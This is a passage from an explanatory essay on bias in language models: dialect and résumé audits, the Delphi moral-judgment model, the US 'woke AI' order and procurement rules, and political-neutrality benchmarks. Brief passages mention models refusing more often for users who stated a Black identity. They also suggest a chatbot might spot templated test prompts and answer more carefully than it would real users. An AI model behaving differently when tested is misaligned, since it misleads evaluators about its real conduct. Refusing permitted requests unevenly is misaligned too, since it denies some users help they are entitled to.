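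All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. But they all called writers of AAE hireable less often than writers of SAE, by 31 points. The dialect gap was 77 points for whether a text sounded professional and 18 points for whether the writer was intelligent, although three models did not show the second gap.

Prejudice in the models does not explain all 77 points. Many American employers would call the same text unprofessional, so a model that answers "no" may be predicting their reaction accurately. That would be a social bias without a statistical one, like the accurate forecast that minority students would do less well at a university that held them back. This explanation does not work for judgments of intelligence, because dialect is not evidence of how intelligent a speaker is.

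Törnberg suggests that the two hireability results differ because bias based on names is easier to find than bias based on dialect. Anyone can swap Emily for Lakisha in a prompt and compare the answers, so developers have had a reason to correct that difference, and seem to have overcorrected it. An employer who checked these models by swapping names would have found no prejudice against Black applicants, and could then have unknowingly used them to reject people for writing in AAE. When developers can train a model to pass a test, a pass is weak evidence about anything the test doesn't measure. Even when race was signaled by names, the models Törnberg tested rated all four minority groups as less self-disciplined than white people, though only by 3 to 6 points.

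Dialect doesn't always bring worse treatment. Haq and Saldías asked two small open models to finish sentences from Wikipedia on topics such as politics and religion. The user either stated an identity or wrote the instruction in a dialect. With one of the models, Google's Gemma 3, users who said they were Black were 7.5 percentage points more likely to get no proper answer than users who said they were white. Writing in AAE had almost no such effect. The models also softened their answers less for users who wrote in dialect. When asked about a former congressman, they mentioned "legal trouble" to a user who stated a minority identity, but told a user who wrote in dialect about a conviction for corruption.

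Haq and Saldías regard the blunter answers as a risk, but they are an improvement for a user who wants to know what happened. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. Most of the others were replies such as a request for the full prompt, which could reflect confusion as easily as caution. But confusion would not explain why changing "White" to "Black" made confusion more common.

### Why résumé tests disagree

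Researchers have most often tested language models for bias with résumés, usually by adapting the experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented applications. The results seem contradictory, since studies disagree on whether models favour men or women, and white or Black applicants. A study of about 361,000 résumés found that models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

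One reason is that the models differ. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call an applicant for a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. The callback rate from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points a field experiment had found among large US employers. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the newer models favoured women.

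Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to post-training, which fits the results on names and dialect. But they compared models by release date and did not vary the training, and only one of their models was from 2023.

The cues in the résumé matter too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race varied much more from model to model. The male and female versions differed in more than the name. For example, the man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and the woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". This may explain why the result seems to contradict the finding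 that newer models favour women.

To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues swapped names and descriptions on 300 résumés and tested the four models still available. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, none of them with GPT-4o mini. For that model, a test that changed everything would have found a clear bias that a test changing only the name would have missed.

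A question about pay also differs from one about interviews. Women earn less than comparable men, so a lower estimate for a woman may partly be an accurate prediction. An employer who used that estimate to set her pay would help maintain the gap that makes it accurate.

Text unrelated to the applicant can also change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning, which sounded neutral. Editing the models'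 internal representations of race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the wording of the job advertisement determined which group did better. With inclusive wording, models acting as recruiters recommended white candidates less strongly than others. With wording that hinted at exclusion, the average score for Black candidates fell from 8.45 to 6.25, the largest drop of any group.

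Researchers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used résumés without names as the baseline. When a résumé had a name from any of three racial groups, one version of Gemini marked down an underqualified candidate, and one version of Claude marked up well-qualified candidates. A researcher who compared the groups only with one another could have missed both effects.

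These results give no single answer to whether language models favour white men. Each résumé test measures one model with one prompt and one set of cues, so an employer who changes any of these needs a new test. The employer may have to defend the result in court. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face a class action alleging discrimination by race, sex and age.

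### Whether the tests resemble real use

These experiments differ from real decisions, since courts don't sentence people based on tweets and few people write job applications the way they write to friends. Much of the dialect is also artificial. Törnberg made his AAE texts by applying a list of grammatical features to 35 messages, and Haq and Saldías used a single invented instruction. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) make this criticism of most earlier tests in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, and used 100 excerpts from recorded conversations instead. But they measured how well models recognize AAE grammar and continue a conversation, so their results can't show whether models would also judge natural speech negatively.

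Hofmann and colleagues accept that they constructed the details of their tasks, but reply that employers already use software to analyse applicants' social media posts, where people do write in dialect. Because only the dialect differs in an artificial test, it can establish that a model responds to dialect, but the size of the response in a real hiring system remains unknown. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own results, because a person may review the model's ratings before anyone makes a decision.

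A more realistic test can also make a model look worse. Karvonen and Marks got reassuring results from a simple test, but bias appeared when they made the prompt more like one an employer would use. The bias favoured the groups that people usually expect to be disadvantaged, so the result doesn't confirm the findings on dialect, but it does show that an unrealistic test can miss a bias as well as exaggerate one.

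Social scientists commonly use language models to label thousands of posts as angry or toxic, the same task Törnberg tested. His models labelled AAE messages as angry 15 percentage points more often than the same messages in SAE. Suppose a researcher studies two groups whose posts are equally angry, one writing in SAE and the other in AAE. If the model labels 30% of the first group's posts as angry, it could label about 45% of the second group's that way, and the researcher would wrongly report that the second group was angrier.

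## Machine moral judgment: the Delphi experiment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, put online a model called Delphi that judges whether actions are right or wrong. Visitors could type "helping a friend" and read "It's good", or "helping a friend spread fake news" and read "It's bad". A researcher can find out whether a post expresses anger by asking the person who wrote it, but it is harder to say what anyone could check to find out whether ignoring a friend's phone call is wrong.

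In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues say they trained Delphi on examples instead of giving it moral principles because people have not agreed on the principles, and scientists who picked some would be imposing their own values. In the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible but think that learning from many people's judgments comes closer to it.

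### Where the judgments came from

Delphi's training data, Norm Bank, combines several older collections of judgments by paid crowd workers. The largest, Social Chemistry, contains about 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. On one of the forums, "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Crowd workers then wrote rules of thumb about the situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Another collection excludes divisive subjects, such as capital punishment, by design.

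About 1.45 million of Norm Bank's 1.67 million examples come from Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules. Software turned each rule into several examples by rephrasing it as a question, adding details of the situation or reversing the judgment. One rule produced both "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "Yes, it's ok", and "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "No, it's ok". The variants help the model handle different wordings, but they don't add anyone's opinion. In the older collections that recorded workers' backgrounds, most workers were educated, white and American.

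### How the researchers scored the answers

Delphi classifies each situation as good, bad or up to the individual, and adds a short verdict in words. Jiang and colleagues tested it on examples held back from training and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3.

| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class as the label | 80.4% | 49.9% | 41.7% |
| Same class, counting "good" and "up to the individual" as one | 93.5% | 68.9% | 52.3% |
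| Verdict on a situation plausible to most of three raters | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Answer to a yes-or-no statement plausible to most of three raters | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

Delphi's best-known accuracy figure, 92.8%, is the average of the last two rows. The papers compare it with 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples, but the 60.2% is an average of two-class scores, and Delphi got about 96% on that measure. A fairer comparison is GPT-3 with 30 examples, which scored 82.8% on the same measure as Delphi's 92.8%. The 2025 paper reports 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples.

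Training on moral judgments clearly made the model better at predicting them, including in 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test whether added details change the verdict. For example, Delphi disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, but not "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It was right on 88.7% of the 259 situations, compared with 75.4% for the better version of GPT-3.

The 92.8% is a weaker result than it sounds because a rater can find an answer plausible without agreeing with it. A rater could accept "It's rude" for ignoring a call even if they would have written "It's understandable" before seeing that answer. The 80.4% in the top row comes closer to measuring agreement.

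### What users found

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and many of the answers were bad. According to a Futurism article in the AI Incident Database, Delphi answered "It's okay" to "a white man walking towards you at night" but gave a clearly racist answer about a black man. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reports that Delphi rated being a white man as "more morally acceptable" than being a Black woman, and approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi considered it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. The institute added a disclaimer within days.

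Jiang and colleagues report other failures that have little to do with prejudice. Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15 pm but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" as okay. Delphi is consistent in the narrow sense that it applies the same calculation to every sentence, but it gives different verdicts on cases with no moral difference between them.

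To measure prejudice more systematically, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the disagreements may have described how the world treats poor people.

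Jiang and colleagues then collected new judgments on 78,131 queries from users, many of them about race or gender, and retrained the model, which cut the 1.3% to 0.7%. Another version combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It did better on morally charged trick questions and slightly worse on Norm Bank. Both repairs required somebody to decide which of the crowd's judgments were mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that using the Declaration as a standard excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. Choosing that standard was a moral decision that they did not learn from the examples, though few readers will object to it.

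### What a correct answer could mean

Suppose Delphi's verdict on ignoring a friend's call is "It's rude", and the test counts this as correct. The verdict might be a report of what the annotators think. The accuracy figures support this reading best, since they measure how well Delphi's answers match the judgments of crowd workers.

Delphi's output might instead be a prediction of what most people would think. Its creators described it as based on how an "average" American might judge. The test can't confirm this, because the researchers did not record who the raters were, and the annotators are not a representative sample of Americans. As with the vaccination surveys, collecting more judgments from the same kinds of people would not remove an error they share. The prediction is even less reliable for other countries. For example, Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal,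 although people there consider it unclean.

Finally, the verdict might be a claim about what is right. The accuracy figures don't support such a claim, because the test's only record of right and wrong is the judgments themselves. A model trained and tested on the opinions of slaveholders could also score 92.8%. Even a verdict that everyone accepts is little evidence of the principle behind it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that people who judge actions by rules and people who judge them by consequences would both call killing four people worse than killing one.

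### From a 60 to 40 split to one verdict

Suppose 100 crowd workers consider a father who reads his teenage daughter's messages because he is worried about her. Sixty call it wrong and 40 call it okay. A language model trained on all 100 answers does best when its probabilities match their frequencies, as in next-word prediction, so it should give "wrong" a probability of 60%. But if the model shows only the more likely answer, a visitor reads "It's wrong", just as they would if 99 of the 100 workers had called it wrong.

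The test score doesn't show the split either, because an answer counts as fully correct whenever most raters accept it. If each rater has a 60% chance of accepting "It's wrong", the chance that at least two out of three accept it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With 101 raters, the chance of a majority rises to about 98%, although around 40 of them still disagree.

### Whether averaging turns description into prescription

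Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reject the claim that Delphi only describes morality. A survey describes its respondents' opinions, but Delphi takes a situation that its annotators may never have seen and returns "It's wrong", a statement about how people ought to act. This makes the average opinion the standard of correctness. They mention a famous contest in which the average guess at an ox's weight came very close to the truth. Anyone can check an ox's weight, though, and they think treating morality the same way is a category error. They add that most people in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma, and that a model trained on those people's judgments could inherit the prejudice.

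*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), a peer-reviewed critique of Delphi, argues that societies change their moral views through dispute, as they did over slavery. Someone who disagrees with Delphi has nobody to argue with, because its verdicts are not any particular person's. The paper also objects that Norm Bank mixes morality with other matters. For example, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgment.

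Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them, and that readers can take Delphi's answers the same way. They do not make the further argument needed to show that everyone should follow the majority. They also warn against using Delphi for advice.

The comparison with the survey only partly answers the criticism. The World Values Survey breaks down its results by country or region, so readers know whose opinions they are. Readers who see Delphi's answer "It's wrong" can't tell whose opinion it is or how many people disagreed. An answer such as "60 of 100 American crowd workers called this wrong" would remove much of the problem. Jiang and colleagues list models that can express a range of opinions as a question for future research.

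Talat and colleagues argue that conflicting judgments are no use for building a consistent ethics. Jiang and colleagues have a stronger reply to this objection. They answer that moral philosophers usually start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts this way. Its training follows whichever judgment is more common, not the reasons that lead a philosopher to give up an intuition.

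### A realist, a relativist and an ideal observer

Whether Delphi could be objective about right and wrong depends partly on what morality is, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately take no side on that. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. For them, Delphi's verdicts are objective only if the judgments it was trained on reflect those facts. Talat and colleagues' comparison with the ox won't persuade realists, who think moral questions have true answers even if nobody can measure them as they would an ox's weight.

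The realist can also make the best case for pooling judgments. Jiang and colleagues compare pooling to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses is usually closer than a single guess. The mathematics is the same as for the raters. If each person has a 60% chance of being right about a moral question, and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. One annotator may err because of tiredness and another because of a recent quarrel, but such errors differ in direction and largely cancel out.

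People's errors are not independent when they share a source, such as a prejudice or an upbringing. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of all questions, but a common prejudice reduces this to 20% on the remaining fifth. Each annotator is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 such annotators will be right on nearly all of the first group of questions and wrong on nearly all of the rest, so its accuracy stays at about 80% however many similar annotators are added. On the questions affected by prejudice, the majority does worse than a single annotator, who is right 20% of the time.

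A moral realist has no official count to show which questions those are. Agreement between people from very different societies is indirect evidence, because a judgment they reach separately is less likely to come from a shared prejudice. Norm Bank's annotators are too similar to provide much of this evidence.

For a relativist, "wrong" means wrong by the standards of some community. An accurate model of those standards would be accurate about morality, at least for that community. This view is the most favourable to Delphi, but the model would have to specify which community's standards it describes. Delphi's verdict on "drinking coffee if you're Mormon" was "you shouldn't", though most of its verdicts name no group. An average over several communities may not match the standards of any of them. Many relativists would add that a community's standards are not just whatever most members say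 when asked, because members can misunderstand or misapply them.

An ideal-observer theorist holds that an act is wrong if a fully informed, impartial and consistent person would disapprove of it. Delphi's annotators often had only a line or two of text to judge from, and its verdicts on drumming are inconsistent. Researchers could get closer to the ideal by giving annotators more facts, or by discarding judgments that change when only a person's race changes. But they would have to decide which facts matter and what counts as impartial, so a closer approximation would depend more on their own moral judgment.

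### Advice that people prefer

In more recent studies, people rate a language model's moral reasoning directly, without using crowd labels. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* describes one in which 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. The human evaluations came from university students, so the study did not compare GPT-4 with experts.

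Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, made a harder comparison, between advice from GPT-4 and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They showed both sets of advice to people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024), reports no significant difference in how useful these groups found the two.

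A later model, GPT-4o, did better. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas from the same column. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

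These ratings are good evidence that many people find the advice acceptable, which matters to someone deciding whether to offer it. They can't show that the advice is right, because the researchers had no correct answers to compare it with. A rater calls one answer more accurate when it fits the rater's own views or sounds better. The title of one reply to the study with 299 adults, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the writing. Post-training on human ratings may also contribute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should take such tests with a grain of salt because the column's questions are so difficult.

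Ratings from the panel of academics and clergy are more informative than those from a general audience, because the panel's members are used to examining moral arguments. But a rating records a reader's first judgment of the advice, and nobody in these studies had to follow the advice or defend it to the other people in the dilemma.

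## Politically neutral chatbots: who writes the definition

Delphi's makers relied on crowd workers' judgments instead of writing down moral principles. The US government has taken the opposite approach to political bias by writing a specification, a statement in words of what a system is supposed to do. The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), signed that July, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means models answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" means they are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

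The order's best example is a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and the American Founding Fathers in its pictures. Anyone can check such pictures against the historical record. Other cases are harder, because the order also counts the use of concepts like "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI. Suppose an official asks a chatbot why employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment called applicants with typically white names more often. If the chatbot mentions unconscious bias as a possible cause, readers could disagree about whether the answer is truthful or dogma, and the order doesn't settle the question. It names one dogma, which its critics associate with the left, and gives no test for recognizing others. At the signing, President Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*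 (2025).

The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model may pick up a political lean from web text or from raters without its developer intending it. Vendors can disclose partisan judgments by publishing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. The order therefore combines a demand for neutrality with a weaker demand for openness, and it is unclear how far openness can make up for a lean.

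### From the order to the contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, had to turn the order into purchasing rules. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB doesn't prescribe a test or a passing score. On the website Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

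The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use, tried to write neutrality into a contract clause. Its first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), brought back DEI as the example of a dogma. It also let the government test models for bias with benchmarks it did not have to disclose. The law firm Venable (2026) quotes a revised draft that barred contractors from embedding partisan judgments through their choice of training data, further training or system prompts. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that a coalition of contractors objected that companies supplying someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

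The final clause mostly drops the disputed wording. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective on factual questions. But the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time, so the officials who write the tests will decide in practice what counts as ideological. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

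In a memo issued a day later, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo comes with template contract language that each part of the department can adapt. A company that sells the same chatbot through GSA and to the Pentagon may therefore have to meet two different descriptions of an unbiased answer.

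### How developers test their own models

Developers do much of the measuring themselves, and they don't all measure the same thing. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from different political perspectives. One asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into believing that children are a curse. OpenAI wrote reference answers that follow its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and used them to develop a marking scheme. A language model marks each answer from the model being tested from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased). Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* identifies this grader as GPT-5 Thinking, another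 OpenAI model.

The Decoder lists five faults that make an answer biased in this test: dismissing the user's view, reinforcing it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show any political bias. That figure depends heavily on what people ask, since a request for a recipe, for example, gives a model little opportunity for political bias.

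Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", as Fortune (2025) reports, so it tests models with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that the law weakens it. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally thorough, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the tested model refused to answer. A one-sided essay can do well on the main measure if the model writes an equally good essay for the other side. OpenAI grades each answer separately in its test, so the same essay could count as reinforcing the user's view.

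xAI has given its chatbot Grok a written instruction on the subject, which Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, quote. If a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the restriction and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". The instruction contains no measure of what is non-partisan and leaves the decision to the model. It could also permit Grok to answer a request for a one-sided essay with a balanced one. If Grok did this to only one side, Anthropic's test would count it as uneven.

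AI graders sometimes disagree about what is neutral. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Khetan and Khetan asked three AI judges to score a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The balanced answer averaged 15.5. Either the judges lean slightly to the right of the people who chose that answer, or the answer leaned slightly left, and there was no independent standard to show which.

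*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also compares answers in pairs, but it looks at tone as well as effort. The researchers asked models to praise or criticize paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

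Phan and colleagues score tone and helpfulness separately because a model that hedges about everything is balanced but unhelpful. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for consistent tone and 76% for helpfulness. These scores depend on the pairs being true counterparts. If one president really had a worse record than the other, a fair critic would treat them differently, and the test would count that difference as bias.

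### One question, four definitions

If a user asks whether the United States should tax carbon emissions, a chatbot that stays neutral by giving no opinion would explain how such a tax works and leave the decision to the user.

A chatbot that gives each side equal space would write one paragraph for a carbon tax and one against it. If many opponents say that emissions don't warm the climate, the second paragraph would include that claim.

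A chatbot that follows expert consensus would have to reject the claim and state that emissions warm the climate. It might add that most economists consider a tax a cheap way to reduce emissions. But it could not give a full answer from that consensus alone, because expertise doesn't settle how much people should pay now to benefit people later.

A chatbot designed for equal approval needs a survey. Suppose its developer shows the other three answers to supporters and opponents of the tax, who rate each one from 0 to 1.

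| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Equal space | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Expert consensus | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Both groups approve equally of the answer with no opinion, but both prefer the one with equal space, so the developer can discard the no-opinion answer. Of the remaining two, the equal-space answer has the smaller gap in approval between the groups, so it wins. With different respondents, another answer might have won.

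The US order can require two of these answers at once. Its truth-seeking principle suggests following expert consensus, while a buyer could easily read its neutrality principle as requiring equal space.

### What opposing sides both approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose and test the approval definition in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They first keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, those for which no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They then choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They call this maximum equal approval.

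The researchers chose 20 divisive US issues that depend largely on values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. From Reddit posts, they took 200 questions that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

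The 7,434 participants, recruited online, each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree".

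| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
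| Conservative (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. People who disagree about gun control can therefore approve of the same answer about it, though 0.60 is closer to the midpoint than to "agree". On average, each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer written from its own point of view.

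The drop in approval was larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

Most models' usual answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's answers pleased both about equally on average, but they leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer pleased one side more than Grok's did without pleasing the other less. Which model counts as neutral also depends on the definition. A version of Grok 4.1 had the best combined score of any leading commercial model in Phan and colleagues' test, but Grok 4.1 never gave the most neutral answer in PARETO.

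These results come closest to being objective in the sense of agreement between people with different standpoints. As with the vaccination surveys, they depend on who answered. Conservatives who take paid online surveys may trust AI more than other conservatives do, and the same could be true of liberals. The researchers also decided what the two sides of each issue were. For future work, they suggest including a position if enough people hold it. With room for four positions, any like-minded group making up at least a quarter of the population would be represented, however good or bad its arguments.

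### Whether approval tracks truth

In the hypothetical carbon tax survey, the expert-consensus answer lost because opponents disliked it, and they might have disliked it just as much if every sentence in it were true. A developer who wanted equal approval from both sides would have a reason to remove the sentence about warming. If both sides share a false belief, an answer that repeats it may please everyone.

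Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth. They partly avoid the problem by choosing issues that facts alone can't decide. They also expect the search for equal approval to push models towards accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side and to weak arguments for their own. In support they cite evidence that political motives help crowds check facts.

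This should work when people on one side can recognize the other side's false claims, but it's less likely to work when a claim is technical and neither side knows the evidence. Stray and colleagues leave to future research whether their definition makes answers more factual. Until someone tests that, a high approval score is evidence that people trust an answer, but only weak evidence that the answer is accurate.

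### Approximating neutrality

No answer to the carbon tax question satisfies all four definitions. In a 2025 paper, Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible but can be approximated. Stray and colleagues give a reason to accept the first claim by imagining a chatbot that never changes anyone's political opinions. If a user supported a policy because they were mistaken about its effects, the chatbot would have to hide the facts that could change the user's mind.

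Refusing to answer avoids taking sides, and Stray and colleagues cite Fisher's paper for the view that refusal can be a valid form of neutrality. But OpenAI's test counts an unjustified refusal as bias, and Phan and colleagues' test counts refusals as unhelpful. Making a chatbot more neutral in one way can therefore make it less neutral in another.

Developers can approximate political neutrality once they have chosen a way to measure it. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with rewards for balanced and helpful answers. Its score for consistent tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than those of any commercial model they tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the final ones, so the model was not simply trained to satisfy the judge that scored it. Other AI judges ranked the models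 in the same order, but all the judges could share a political lean that their agreement would not reveal.

### How the prompts affect the measured slant

Even after choosing a definition, a tester can get different results by writing the questions differently. *Templated or fully synthetic* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares two common ways of writing them. One puts topics into a fixed template, such as "give me a description of X", and the other has a language model write prompts that imitate real ones. Chalkidis made 2,700 prompts with each method, on six topics including immigration, climate change and the war between Russia and Ukraine.

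The same model appeared to lean differently depending on the method, even when the topic and the user's supposed opinion stayed the same. The difference was clearest for prompts meant to be neutral, where the templates exaggerated the model's lean in the direction suggested by the words that replaced X. Some of the slant found with such a test may therefore come from the tester's wording.

The templates were also less realistic. Three people ranked sets of three prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. They put the real prompt first 39% of the time, the one written by a language model 36% of the time and the template 25% of the time. AI models that did the same task picked out the templates even more clearly. A chatbot might therefore recognize a template as a test and answer it more carefully than it would a user, though Chalkidis did not test whether this happens. The prompts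 written by a language model have a weakness too, since they came from Claude Opus 4.8 and may reflect what that model treats as a neutral question.

The tone of a question also affects how neutral a chatbot appears. Participants in PARETO approved less of answers to politically charged questions, and The Decoder reports that strongly liberal prompts produced more bias in OpenAI's test than conservative ones. A developer could make a model look more neutral by testing it on calmer questions. In federal contracting, a vendor and an agency could test the same chatbot honestly and disagree about whether it is neutral because they asked it different questions.

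## Whether any learning system can be free of values

A chatbot that discusses abortion or carbon taxes is unlikely to be free of values. A program that reads handwritten postcodes seems a better candidate, because people agree on what a 7 is whatever their politics. If even that program must contain value judgments, then no machine can produce output that is objective in the sense of being value-free, however carefully it is built.

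Johnson argues that no possible design could avoid values, for all algorithms that work on real data and affect people's lives. Johnson separates this claim from two weaker ones: that data carry the patterns of the society that produced them, and that designers bring in their own values. The cases so far support both weaker claims, but better data and more careful designers might fix those problems. This section considers only the stronger claim.

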